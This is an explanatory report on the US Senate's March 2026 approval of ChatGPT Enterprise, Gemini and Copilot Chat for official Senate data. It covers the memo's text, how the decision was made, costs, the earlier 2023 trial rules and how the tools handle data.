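# The US Senate's approval of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official use

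## What did the Senate approve in March 2026, and who made the decision?

On 9 March 2026, the official in charge of the US Senate's computers told staff in a one-page memo that they could use three artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots in their official work: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Senate aides already had permission to try such programs on harmless material. The new permission covered "Senate data", meaning the information that belongs to the Senate's official work.

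In March 2026, the chief information officer (CIO) in the office of the Senate Sergeant at Arms, the officer responsible for the chamber's security and computers, cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for Senate staff to use. This was an administrative decision, and no senator voted on it. The CIO did not require anyone to use a chatbot, and senators can still set their own rules for their staff.

### How the memo became public

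The CIO wrote the memo for Senate staff, and it became public when The New York Times reported on it on Tuesday 10 March. The Spokesman-Review also ran the article, under the title *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The Times had reviewed the memo but quoted only a few sentences from it. It had also asked both parties' spokespeople on the Intelligence Committee, where some aides handle classified material, what policies applied there. The Republicans did not immediately respond, and the Democrats declined to comment, citing security.

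The technology news site 404 Media published the full text of the memo on Wednesday 11 March. *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* (2026) is the best public evidence of what the CIO approved, because it includes the products' full names: Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google Workspace with Gemini Chat, and OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise. Each company sells several products under one brand, and approval of ChatGPT Enterprise does not cover the free version of ChatGPT. Copilot Chat was available to every Senate employee that day. The CIO also promised each employee one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, with details to follow within thirty days.

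FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, published *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* on Thursday 12 March, having obtained its own copy of the document. FedScoop asked the Sergeant at Arms how the office had approved the tools and how it was buying them, but got no answer. OpenAI and Google did not respond either, and Microsoft declined to comment. Most of what the article added came from Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan nonprofit that trains congressional staff in AI and tracks both chambers' internal rules. Wilson said these were the first tools approved for use with official data under a framework the Senate created in October 2025. The Senate has not published the framework, so outsiders depend on Wilson's reading of it.

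Jennifer Hemingway, Sergeant at Arms since January 2025, confirmed the approval under her own name six weeks after the memo, when she asked a Senate appropriations subcommittee for funding on 22 April. "We approved three generative AI platforms for use with Senate data," she wrote in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (2026). Generative AI produces text, pictures or other material on request. She also partly explained how the decision was made. Her office had issued an AI policy for the Senate and established an AI Governance Board at the start of the federal fiscal year in October, and it approved the three platforms with the board's support.

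This identifies the office responsible but leaves much unknown about the people involved and their reasons. Hemingway did not name the board's members in her testimony or describe the tests a product has to pass, and none of the March reports named the CIO.

### The Sergeant at Arms and the chief information officer

The Senate's sergeant at arms began as its doorkeeper. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Sergeant at Arms and Doorkeeper* (2025), a primer by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Senate elected James Mathers as doorkeeper during the First Congress and gave the doorkeeper the added authority of a sergeant at arms in 1798. The holder is now the chamber's chief law enforcement and protocol officer, who has custody of the Senate gavel, escorts visiting heads of state, and can compel absent senators to attend during some quorum calls.

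The office has built a large administrative operation around those duties. The U.S. Senate Sergeant at Arms' *Recruiting Brochure* (2026) says the office is responsible for "all Senate computers and technology support", as well as telecommunications, printing and photography. Hemingway requested about $400.6 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. She also asked for 44 new posts, which would bring the office's authorised total to 1,094.

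The CIO's post is much newer. William Pickle, then the Sergeant at Arms, created it in 2003 (Roll Call, *Senate’s CIO*, 2003) and gave it to J. Greg Hanson, who had a doctorate in computer science and had been chief software engineer for the Air Force. The Congressional Research Service says the CIO's office now "builds, operates, and supports the Senate's information infrastructure", including helpdesks, data networks, web hosting, telecommunications and information security. An office with those duties would be expected to decide which outside software may receive the Senate's data, so the March decision does not look irregular in that respect.

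Hemingway's background is in congressional administration. Her biography on the U.S. Senate's *Sergeant at Arms Jennifer A. Hemingway* page lists committee staff jobs in both chambers, a job as director of House operations for Speaker Paul Ryan, and previous service as deputy and then acting Sergeant at Arms.

Senators do have some control over the office. They elect its head, the Committee on Rules and Administration oversees it, and the appropriations committee examines its budget. In April Hemingway asked for an increase of $2.8 million to pay for AI licences beyond the 2026 fiscal year. If senators vote on the chatbots at all, it will probably be as one line in a spending bill. That vote would be about who pays for the licences, and only indirectly about whether ChatGPT is fit for Senate work.

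### The staff who may use the tools

The people whom the memo concerned are mostly aides, and mostly not in the CIO's chain of command. The Senate Employment Office, which helps senators fill vacancies, counts approximately 5,000 staff across 100 personal offices (one for each senator) and 24 committee offices. A more detailed count is slightly older. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, went through the Senate's telephone directories for the Congressional Research Service and found 6,019 people listed in 2022:

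| Where they worked in 2022 | Staff listed |
|---|---|
| Senators' offices in Washington | 2,507 |
| Senators' offices in their home states | 1,655 |
| Committees | 1,194 |
| Party leadership offices | 191 |
| Offices of Senate officers and officials | 467 |

The two figures are closer than they look, since the Employment Office's figure leaves out leadership and the administrative offices. The directory lists 5,356 staff in senators' offices and committees combined. Both numbers are approximate. Petersen and Wolanin found no authoritative public count of Senate staff, and they warned that a directory can miss some people and list others twice. Hemingway's figures imply that the Sergeant at Arms alone already had 1,050 authorised posts in 2026, more than double what the directory showed for all officers and officials in 2022. Some of those posts may be vacant or new, but the CIO could well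 have offered a free licence to more than 6,000 employees.

Each senator hires his or her own aides, and each committee answers to its chair, so staff do not work for the Senate as a single employer. The Senate Employment Office advises applicants to consider their political preference and their ties to a state, because hiring managers often look for people who share the senator's politics. Committees are further divided between the chair and the ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *U.S. Senate Internet Services and Technology Resources Usage Rules* (2015) lists the two separately in its definition of a "Senate office". Committee staffs also vary widely in size. In 2022 the Veterans' Affairs Committee had 14 listed staff and the Judiciary Committee had 136.

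Work in a senator's office is mostly reading and writing. Legislative aides follow a subject such as health or defence, research it, and brief the senator before a hearing or a vote. Press staff draft speeches and statements. Others answer letters from residents of the senator's state, or help them with a late pension payment or a visa. The Congressional Research Service reports pay for 24 job titles typical of senators' offices and 15 more used in committees. According to a Washington Post investigation of August 2026, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), staffers do most of Congress's work and have been ghostwriting speeches for almost as long as Congress has existed. A program that drafts and summarises would understandably appeal to them.

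The CIO decides which products may receive Senate data, and each senator or chair decides whether their own aides may use them and for what. A trainer from POPVOX Foundation told the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, that the IT offices prefer this arrangement because they want members to decide how much AI use they are comfortable with from their own staff.

### Chatbots, agents and enterprise licences

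All three approved products are chatbots. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a passage plausibly, then trained further to be a useful assistant. An aide might paste in a ten-page witness statement and ask for a one-page summary. The aide then reads the answer, asks for changes if needed, and decides whether and how to use it.

An agent needs less of this attention. Wilson, in *Keeping Pace*, POPVOX Foundation's newsletter for congressional staff, defined an AI agent as software that can carry out a task or a whole workflow without a person involved at every step. An agent might watch an inbox and send the replies itself, opening files and using other programs to do so. Hemingway's example was an agent that books plane tickets.

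The two overlap somewhat. Wilson described Copilot inside Microsoft Word as an "embedded" agent, but said it handles one task at a time and needs the user at the keyboard for each step. The practical difference is whether a person sees each result before the next step. As of the newsletter's publication in spring 2026, neither the House nor the Senate had formally approved agents for internal use.

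An enterprise licence differs from a personal account mainly in its contract. Anyone can open a personal ChatGPT account with an email address, on the terms the company offers the general public. With an enterprise licence, the organisation holds and pays for the account. It can negotiate what the company may do with the text users enter, and its own administrators can open and close accounts centrally. When an aide leaves a senator's office, for example, the Senate can shut off the aide's enterprise account, but not one the aide opened privately. Copilot Chat gives the Senate the same control through the Microsoft 365 contract it already had.

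### Why "Senate data" is the important phrase

In 2023 the Senate had allowed ChatGPT and two rivals for research and evaluation, but only with non-sensitive data, FedScoop reported. An aide preparing for a hearing on hospital payments could ask a chatbot how Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, sets its rates. But the aide could not safely paste in the senator's draft questions or a confidential letter from a hospital in the senator's state, even though most of the job involves material like that.

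When staff paste a draft into a chatbot, they send it to computers that another company may run, and they then depend on that company's security and promises. Visiting a web page mainly brings information in, so approving chatbots for Senate data was a bigger step, and the CIO's office had to take it. Despite the approval, the Senate's AI policy still advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information or details of physical security, according to POPVOX Foundation's review, which the Times cited.

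The CIO did not define "Senate data" in the memo. The closest official definition the public can read is in a statute, section 6628 of title 2 of the United States Code, and it is very broad. In FindLaw's text of the law, Senate data covers an office's email and other electronic communications, any other data including metadata (the record of who sent what and when), and any "other information of the Senate office". A "Senate office" can be a senator, a committee, an employee or even an intern. The CIO did not cite this law, so the memo may use the term differently.

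Congress wrote the section so that a Senate office keeps possession of its information when a company transmits, processes or stores it for the office. The company is not considered to have acquired possession, custody or control of the data. If a prosecutor or litigant serves a demand on the company instead of the senator, and the office or the company promptly objects, a court must quash the demand where compliance would disclose Senate data.

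The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Treatment of electronic services provided by Sergeant at Arms* shows that Congress rewrote this law's definition in November 2025, in a package that also let senators sue the United States over certain disclosures, and then repealed the whole package on 3 February 2026. The December 2020 wording was therefore back in force when the CIO sent staff the memo five weeks later. It protects data held by providers of "electronic communication service" or "remote computing service". A chatbot that runs on a company's servers plausibly counts as the second, but Congress chose those words almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

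## What exactly does the memo allow, and what does it leave out?

The memo text that 404 Media published has about 300 words in sixteen sentences, ten of which are about Copilot Chat alone. The CIO wrote much less about Gemini and ChatGPT. Some later reports wrongly applied a statement about Copilot Chat to all three products.

### The permission and its conditions

The CIO wrote in the memo's first sentence that the office "has approved the use of three Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) platforms with Senate data". That sentence doesn't list permitted tasks or exclude any kind of Senate data, so taken alone it would let an aide put any official document into any of the three products for any purpose. Near the end, however, the CIO wrote that the use of AI tools "is governed by the Senate AI Policy and applicable office-level policies". The Senate has not published that policy, and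 FedScoop found it unclear how each office treats the tools. Outsiders can therefore learn from the memo which products the CIO approved, but not what a particular aide may do with them.

The CIO described the three products very unevenly:

| | Copilot Chat | Gemini Chat | ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff could start | At once | After the Senate assigns a licence | After the Senate assigns a licence |
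| Cost to the employee | None | None, if chosen instead of ChatGPT | None, if chosen instead of Gemini |
| Examples of suitable work | Yes | None | None |
| Statements about data protection | Yes | None | None |
| Link to a training course | Yes | None | None |

The CIO approved Gemini and ChatGPT for use "with the assignment of a Senate license". On that wording, an aide who already had a personal ChatGPT subscription could not start pasting in the senator's drafts on 9 March. Until the Senate assigned the aide a licence, Copilot Chat was the only one of the three tools that the aide could use with official data.

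The CIO did not say whether aides or their offices would choose between Gemini and ChatGPT, whether an aide could switch later, or whether an office could pay for the second product itself. The promised follow-up notice, due by 8 April, may have included those details. The CIO set no date for the licences themselves.

The Times of India's *US Senate to employees* reproduced a slightly longer version of the memo, with a title ("Artificial Intelligence Platforms Approved for Senate Use") and a help-desk telephone number, neither of which changes what staff may do. It also includes a note that the internal links work only on the Senate network. Those links lead to the Copilot Chat course and to an AI page on Webster, the Senate's internal website, so staff could read a good deal more than the public can.

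### What some reports got wrong

The CIO wrote that Copilot Chat "can help with routine Senate work", such as drafting and editing documents, summarising information, preparing talking points and briefing material, and doing research and analysis. WDBO, an Orlando radio station, reported that the CIO had approved all three chatbots for tasks like drafting and research. RedState's *Senate Clears ChatGPT for Staff but Anthropic's Claude Is Nowhere* also said that offices could use all three for "research, drafting, and analysis work", then quoted the sentence about Copilot.

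This mistake probably does little harm in practice. The approval covers all three products without naming any tasks, and the CIO presumably expects staff with ChatGPT licences to use them for drafting. But anyone who makes the mistake is treating a product description as a rule. The memo permits translating a letter from Spanish as much as summarising one, although translation is not among the examples. Readers who apply the list of uses to ChatGPT and Gemini may also assume that the data protection assurances cover them, but the CIO gave both the list and the assurances only for Copilot Chat.

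RedState also reported that the memo "warns offices not to enter classified or sensitive information into the systems". The published text contains no such warning, and the word "classified" does not appear in it. The claim may come from a hasty reading of the New York Times article that The Spokesman-Review carried. The article raised the handling of classified material as an open question and separately mentioned the Senate AI Policy's advice against entering personal information. A reader could easily combine these points and attribute them to the memo.

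The missing warning does not amount to permission. The Times noted that committee aides with security clearances already work under strict protocols, and nothing in the memo suggests that the CIO meant to relax them. The Times asked the Sergeant at Arms' office whether those aides had received separate guidance about chatbots, but the office did not immediately respond.

The CIO also did not tell staff to check a chatbot's answers before using them, although chatbots sometimes invent facts. That instruction may well be in the training course or the Senate AI Policy.

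### What the memo leaves out

The CIO gave no reasons for choosing these three products and did not mention the ones left out, such as Anthropic's Claude. The CIO also did not describe the tests that the three had passed.

The memo also omits contract terms, including how long OpenAI or Google keeps the text that staff enter, whether either company may train its models on it, and what either must do after a security breach. The CIO addressed some of these points for Copilot Chat but none for ChatGPT or Gemini. The CIO also approved the products by name, without specifying the language model inside them. This gap will matter more over time because companies often replace those models, and the memo does not specify whether a new model needs a new review.

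The CIO also set no rule on whether an aide must tell the senator that a chatbot drafted a briefing, or tell a constituent that it drafted a reply. The CIO did not tell staff whether to keep the exchanges they have with ChatGPT while drafting, or for how long. These exchanges may show how an office arrived at a position, and a historian or an ethics investigator might want to read them.

The memo's omissions may not mean much, since a one-page notice to staff is a poor place for contract clauses and the Senate AI Policy may cover disclosure and records in detail. But the public cannot check. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of its approved tools or of the requirements for approval. In her view, this makes it hard to hold the chambers accountable or to compare them with executive agencies, which publish much of their AI governance.

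### Whether the licences arrived

The best official evidence on the rollout is Hemingway's budget testimony of 22 April, two weeks after the CIO's deadline for details. "We are offering each Senate user a license," she wrote, for either Gemini or ChatGPT. She did not report how many employees had accepted the offer or which product they preferred.

The Sergeant at Arms had restarted a working group on AI, open to all Senate staff, and it had more than 300 members from 78 Senate offices. They meet online to discuss what they need and compare successes and problems. The membership suggests broad interest across the chamber, but it doesn't show how many aides have licences, since some members may not have one and some licence holders may not have joined.

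McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported for NPR on 23 September that Senate offices had access to chatbots like ChatGPT, though not to more advanced tools. At least some of the promised licences therefore seem to have reached staff by the autumn, but how many is still unknown.

Having one licence for each Senate employee doesn't mean that every employee will use one. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January 2026. By August, according to the Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, roughly half were in use, and House officials had extended the deal. The Senate's rate of use could be quite different, because its employees choose between two products and already have Copilot Chat.

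### Who pays

"At no cost" in the memo means no cost to the employee. Offices do not pay either, according to Hemingway's testimony. The Sergeant at Arms pays from its budget, and the Microsoft 365 contract already covers Copilot Chat.

The Sergeant at Arms had recently done the same with ordinary office software. Hemingway testified in May 2025 that offices had been spending an average of $300 per user on Microsoft Enterprise licences. In January 2025 her office took over the cost for the year, using $2.55 million from existing funds. She asked for the same amount for fiscal 2026, and the committee agreed. This left offices more of their technology allowance for other things, and in 2026 she made the same argument for paying for AI licences centrally.

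She requested $2.8 million for those licences but did not say what each would cost, how many she expected to buy, or how much of the money would go to OpenAI and to Google.

If about 6,000 employees each took a licence, $2.8 million would come to roughly $470 per person per year. The Microsoft figures imply about 8,500 users, which would lower that to about $330. Neither figure can be taken as the price of a licence, because Hemingway was asking for an increase to a budget that may already have contained some money for AI, and she may have allowed for growth or for higher prices at renewal.

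The Senate's purchasing rules help explain why the actual price is hard to find. The Congressional Record (2026) for 19 May contains the Senate Procurement Regulations, under which procurement information is "sensitive" and "shall not be released to the public". The Senate Rules Committee amended other parts of the regulations that day but did not change this paragraph, so it was presumably in force in March. The rule would have justified the Sergeant at Arms' silence when FedScoop asked how the office was buying the tools.

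The regulations also show that a senator may have had to approve the spending. Since the May amendments, the Sergeant at Arms can approve a new contract of up to $500,000 alone. For an order of between $500,000 and $1 million on an existing federal contract, the office must notify the Rules Committee first. The committee's chair must approve most larger purchases in advance. If the Senate split $2.8 million between two new contracts, one for each company, at least one would be over $1 million and would need the chair's approval. The limits may have been different in March, and the first purchases may have been much smaller.

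### The $1 deals for federal agencies

The first purchases could have been very small, because AI companies were then selling to the government for almost nothing. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, announced a deal with OpenAI under OneGov, a programme in which the government bargains with a software company as one large customer. Previously, each agency had made its own arrangements, often through resellers.

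Before GSA's deal with OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise was on GSA's price list at $191 per user per year. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 and would now pay $1 in total. Google and Anthropic made similar offers. According to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), prices ranged from $0.47 to $1 per agency. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI products, and a GSA official said about 3.4 million people had access.

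It is unclear whether the Senate got such a price. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described the offer as one for the executive branch, and the Senate belongs to the legislative branch. In March 2026 FedScoop could not establish whether the companies had extended similar terms to Congress. Senate regulations let the Sergeant at Arms order from GSA's price list without advertising first, and they count such an order as full and open competition. But some discounts on the list may not apply to the Senate.

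The $1 deals ran out on 30 September 2026, the last day of the fiscal year, and Hemingway asked for $2.8 million to pay for licences after that day. The timing is only weak evidence about whether the Senate had been paying a token price until then. Congress funds its own operations by fiscal year and her testimony was about the next one, so one would expect the same dates either way.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, has argued that promotional prices postpone the real costs. Staff build their work around one product and resist switching, so the buyer has less bargaining power when the discount ends. Her warning applies to the Senate if it took a promotional price. Even if it paid full price, aides who have used one chatbot for a year will not want to switch. The Sergeant at Arms has some protection because the office has approved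 two competing products as well as Copilot Chat, and could threaten to drop one.

In September 2026 GSA announced a new agreement with OpenAI to replace the expiring one, and this time it expressly included the legislative branch. The agreement was due to start on 1 October and run for 27 months. It halves the price of tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, and sets no minimum order. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported that the agreement also removes a standard charge of $15 per user per month.

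GSA did not name the Senate as a customer. If the Sergeant at Arms buys ChatGPT on these terms, the cost will depend on how much text staff put through it. Summarising long hearing transcripts every day will cost far more than asking one question a week. Hemingway drew up her $2.8 million request five months before GSA announced the terms.

The record of the spending bill also doesn't show what happened to that request. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*, a guide to the fiscal 2027 bill, lists a House committee's 34–28 vote for it on 20 May 2026 but no action by the Senate Appropriations Committee.

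## How did the Senate move from limited trials in 2023 to approval for official data?

In 2023 the CIO let Senate staff experiment with chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The office approved products from the same three companies in March 2026. Google has since renamed Bard as Gemini, and Microsoft's Bing chat has become Copilot. The biggest change since the trials is that aides can now enter official data.

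### The 2023 notice

The rules for the early trials are in the Senate Sergeant at Arms' *Conversational AI Services Available for Research and Evaluation*, a short notice to staff that POPVOX Foundation has posted online. The CIO's office had assessed ChatGPT, Bard and Bing AI Chat and put all three at a "moderate level of risk if controls are followed", where controls are precautions that make up for weaknesses in a product. The CIO asked staff to read the required controls for a chatbot before using it, but those documents are on the Senate's internal network, so the public cannot see them.

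The CIO allowed staff to use the chatbots only for research and evaluation, and only with non-sensitive data. Staff had to meet both conditions, although Nextgov/FCW's *Senate's top tech official greenlights research use of generative AI* (2023) presented them as two separate uses. Requiring both ruled out some harmless work. An aide who asked ChatGPT to write a floor speech from published statistics would have met the data condition, but it is hard to call a finished speech research or evaluation.

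The CIO gave staff six guidelines. Staff were to treat a chatbot like a search engine or any other public website, and not expect privacy or accuracy. They were to keep sensitive and private information out of it, and to assume that other people might see anything they entered. The CIO also warned that a series of prompts can reveal something even if no single prompt does. For example, an aide might ask about a company's lawsuits, then about its chief executive, then about how a committee issues subpoenas. Anyone who saw all three questions could guess that the committee was planning an investigation. The last two guidelines were to check the chatbot's answers against other trusted sources and to have a person review anything it wrote.

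Offices could buy ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription for individuals, only with official funds, and OpenAI had temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. The CIO had a limited number of free subscriptions for members of an AI working group. This is probably the group that Hemingway said her office had "restarted" by April 2026.

Accounts differ on when the CIO sent the notice. Nextgov/FCW dated it to December 2023, but a Senate aide said it had arrived in September, according to FedScoop's *Congressional offices experimenting with generative AI, though widespread adoption appears limited* (2024). The copy that POPVOX Foundation posted fits December better, because its links to the risk assessments contain a number that gives the date 7 December 2023 if read as a standard computer timestamp. The CIO may also have sent an earlier version in September.

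The House had set nearly the same limits that June, but only for ChatGPT Plus, in the House Chief Administrative Officer's *Only ChatGPT Plus Chat Bot Authorized for Use with Non-Sensitive Data* (2023). Washington Post reporters, in an investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, traced the first AI guidance on Capitol Hill to a private House meeting in 2024, but both chambers had issued notices before then.

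Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation welcomed the Senate's notice. She told Nextgov/FCW that it would give senators and their aides hands-on experience with a technology they were trying to write laws about.

### How many offices used the tools

In January 2024 the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which oversees the Sergeant at Arms, held a hearing on AI in the legislative branch. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes*, the hearing dealt with the Library of Congress, the Government Publishing Office and the Smithsonian Institution. None of the three runs senators' computers. Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who then chaired the committee, spoke of AI's promise for research and productivity and said that "our laws need to be as sophisticated as the potential threats". That remark was about national laws more than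 rules for Senate aides.

The Library and the Publishing Office also testified to a House committee a week later. Government Executive's *How Congress is gearing up to take advantage of generative AI* reported that the Library was working with the Congressional Research Service on AI that would summarise bills, and that the Publishing Office had three pilot projects. Congress publishes its bills, so summarising them with AI raises few questions about confidentiality. Using AI in senators' offices raised more, because much of what aides read and write there is not public.

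FedScoop asked every member of the House and Senate AI caucuses, informal groups of lawmakers interested in AI, whether their offices were using generative AI. Of the 15 offices that responded, seven used the tools, five did not, and three did not address the question. These numbers probably overstate use across Congress, since lawmakers who join an AI caucus are more likely than their colleagues to try a chatbot. They also combine the two chambers, so the Senate's rate can't be calculated from them.

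The replies show that some of the more interested Senate offices had their own AI policies. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had written policies for his own staff and for the majority staff of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which he then chaired. An aide to Peters told FedScoop that staff could use generative AI but had to protect constituents' privacy and keep sensitive information inside secure Senate channels. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a co-chair of the Senate's AI caucus, also had a policy. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had said that he used AI regularly and encouraged his staff to do the same, but that they were responsible for the final product. Other senators had used AI mainly for effect. Chris Coons opened a hearing with an AI-written parody of "New York, New York", and Richard Blumenthal played a clip of an AI imitating his voice.

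Spending records might have given a better count, since offices had to buy ChatGPT Plus with official funds. A POPVOX scan of Senate spending data from 2024 to March 2026 found no payments identifiable as being for ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. POPVOX cautioned that this does not prove the Senate was not using AI, because the data it had processed so far was partly aggregated and might not name such vendors. Aides could also have used free versions, which would not appear in spending records.

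The Sergeant at Arms' budget requests suggest that AI was not yet a priority. As Sergeant at Arms, Gibson (2024) did not mention it in her May 2024 request, *Testimony of the Honorable Karen H. Gibson*, and neither did Hemingway in May 2025. Both asked for money to support the Senate's growing use of Microsoft 365. Gibson reported "widespread adoption" of Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint Online, Microsoft's online services for messaging and for storing and sharing files. Many offices were presumably keeping official documents on Microsoft's services by then, which must have made Copilot Chat a smaller step for the CIO than if the Senate had kept all its files on its own machines.

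### The October 2025 framework

The AI policy and the governance board that Hemingway described in her testimony both date from October 2025, about two years after the CIO's notice. Wilson told FedScoop that a policy from the same month created two tiers for assessing risk. Hemingway and Wilson were probably describing the same policy, since the dates match, but Hemingway did not mention tiers. The Washington Post reporters, who obtained internal Senate policies, did not describe the tiers either.

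According to Wilson, Tier 1 tools are for non-sensitive Senate data and Tier 2 tools are for official Senate data. An aide could presumably use a Tier 1 tool for much of what the CIO allowed in 2023, such as asking for background on a published bill. The aide could also paste the senator's unpublished amendment to that bill into a Tier 2 tool and ask for a clearer draft.

Each tier corresponds to a kind of data, so an aide who knows a tool's tier has at least a rough idea of what is safe to enter. In 2023, by contrast, aides could not tell this from ChatGPT's "moderate" rating alone, and the CIO had to add separate conditions to explain it.

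This answer is only rough because the two descriptions overlap. A senator's published press release is official but hardly sensitive. "Official" also can't mean everything in the office's files, since the Senate AI Policy still advises staff not to enter personal information. A letter about a late pension payment is part of an office's official work, but it usually contains the writer's name and address. Wilson's short description doesn't specify where such a letter belongs, or whether the framework has further rules for material too sensitive for Tier 2.

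#### How the Senate assesses a tool

The public record contains only parts of the process. The CIO's office was already assessing products before the framework existed, and the 2023 notice shows that this work produced numbered reports, risk ratings and lists of required controls. The ChatGPT report is number 1052 and the Bing AI Chat report is number 1145. If the office numbers its reports in order, it had written about a thousand before the one on ChatGPT, so it added chatbots to a long-standing review routine.

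The office was also trying to strengthen that routine. Gibson asked for $4 million for cybersecurity in 2024, part of it to "fully implement a Risk Management Program". In 2025 Hemingway asked for $1.5 million to cover rising cybersecurity costs and update the risk assessment programme. She said the money would also help reduce risks from the Senate's suppliers. Those risks matter for a chatbot that runs on another company's computers.

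The AI Governance Board is a new step in the process. Hemingway wrote that it provides "structured oversight, strategic direction, and risk management" for new AI technologies. She wrote that the March approvals were made "with the Board's support", which suggests that the board advises and the Sergeant at Arms decides, but she did not explain what happens if the board objects. It is also not public whether the board includes senators, committee staff or independent experts, or only officials from her own office.

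A tool probably goes through a risk assessment by the CIO's office, then a review by the board, then a decision by the Sergeant at Arms' office on which data the tool may receive. The tests are presumably stricter for Tier 2 than for Tier 1, but neither Hemingway nor Wilson confirmed that or said how long the tests take.

#### The NIST risk framework

The best-known American guide to this kind of work is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST published it in January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (establish where and how people will use the system), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

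Neither Hemingway nor Wilson connected the Senate's framework to NIST's. The frameworks share some features, since a governance board would belong under NIST's "govern" and a risk assessment under "map" and "measure". This is weak evidence that the Senate followed NIST, because almost any careful scheme would have a responsible body and a set of tests. NIST's guide does not sort tools by the data they may receive, so the Senate's two tiers do not come from it.

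The evidence for the House is stronger. John Clocker, its deputy chief administrative officer, told a House committee in January 2024 that his office had assessed the chamber's AI governance against the NIST guide, according to Government Executive. The Committee on House Administration (2024) also brought in NIST officials to meet people from across the legislative branch who were starting to write AI policies. Senate officials could have picked up NIST's ideas there, but it isn't clear that any took part.

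### The first approvals for official data

The March approvals came about five months after the framework began and were the first under Tier 2, according to Wilson. Set beside the 2023 notice, the March memo is more permissive on almost every point:

| | 2023 notice | March 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Non-sensitive only | Senate data |
| Purpose | Research and evaluation only | No limit in the memo itself |
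| ChatGPT version | ChatGPT Plus, if an office wanted to pay | ChatGPT Enterprise |
| Who pays for ChatGPT | The office, apart from a few free subscriptions | The Sergeant at Arms |

The switch to enterprise versions probably did much to make approval for official data possible. The CIO's 2023 warnings were appropriate for accounts on a company's standard terms, and an enterprise contract can improve on those terms. However, Hemingway did not give this as the reason or explain in her testimony why the approvals came when they did.

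Pressure to keep up with the executive branch may also have contributed. People familiar with the House's operations told the Post that this was one reason Congress had adopted AI so quickly. One of them argued that Congress cannot oversee federal agencies effectively if its working methods fall behind theirs. They were speaking about the House, but the Senate oversees the same agencies.

In April 2026 Hemingway testified that her office was reviewing more than 40 other AI tools for possible use with Senate data. It also planned to evaluate AI features that companies had added to software the Senate already supported. Those features are easy to overlook because a routine update can add a chatbot to a document editor or mail program that the CIO cleared years ago. The chatbots cleared for official Senate work were still Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini when the Post listed them in August.

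## Where does the text go when an aide types it into one of these tools?

Whatever an aide types into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it, and a copy of the exchange usually stays in storage, often for months. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google promise business customers not to train their models on this text without permission. The companies differ in how their chatbots search the web, how long they keep a chat, and whether they give government customers separate servers.

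In the memo that 404 Media published, the CIO gave staff assurances about data only for Copilot Chat. The Senate's contracts with the three companies are not public, so the best guide is the terms each company publishes for its business customers, although the Senate may have negotiated different ones.

Suppose an aide is preparing for a hearing. The aide pastes the senator's draft questions for the head of a hospital chain into one of these tools, asks for a shorter version, and asks whether the company has been in the news.

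### Copilot Chat

According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, text that an aide types into Copilot Chat goes first to a program called the orchestrator, which runs safety checks and manages the later steps. If web search is on, Copilot Chat writes a short query and sends it to Bing. The language model then receives the aide's text, along with any Bing results, and writes an answer. Before the answer appears on screen, Microsoft stores the prompt and the answer in Exchange, its email system, where the customer can search them later for an audit or a lawsuit.

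The search query leaves Microsoft 365, because Bing runs in separate data centres. In the hospital example, Copilot Chat would probably send Bing the company's name and a word or two about news, but not the senator's questions. But a query can also include the theme of a confidential document. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user uploads a paper on clean energy and asks whether a company has announced a similar approach. Copilot Chat adds the phrase "clean energy policy" from the paper to the search. If the senator's questions were about false billing, the query might pair the company's name with "false billing" before the committee had told anyone about its interest.

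Microsoft removes the user's name and organisation from these queries, so Bing's records should not show that the search came from the Senate. Bing handles the query under a separate agreement between Microsoft and the individual user, though Microsoft adds some contractual protections. An aide can see the exact search terms under the answer for 24 hours, except in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint.

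#### The government cloud

The CIO told staff that data shared with Copilot Chat "stays within the secure Microsoft 365 Government environment". If web search is on, the few words sent to Bing would leave that environment. Microsoft launched Copilot Chat with web search off by default in its Government Community Cloud, one of its services for public bodies, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat general availability for GCC* (2024). Neowin reported that administrators there can switch it on. The CIO did not specify which government cloud the Senate uses or whether web search is on. The memo suggests using Copilot Chat for research, which is harder without the web, but this is only weak evidence that the Senate has switched it on.

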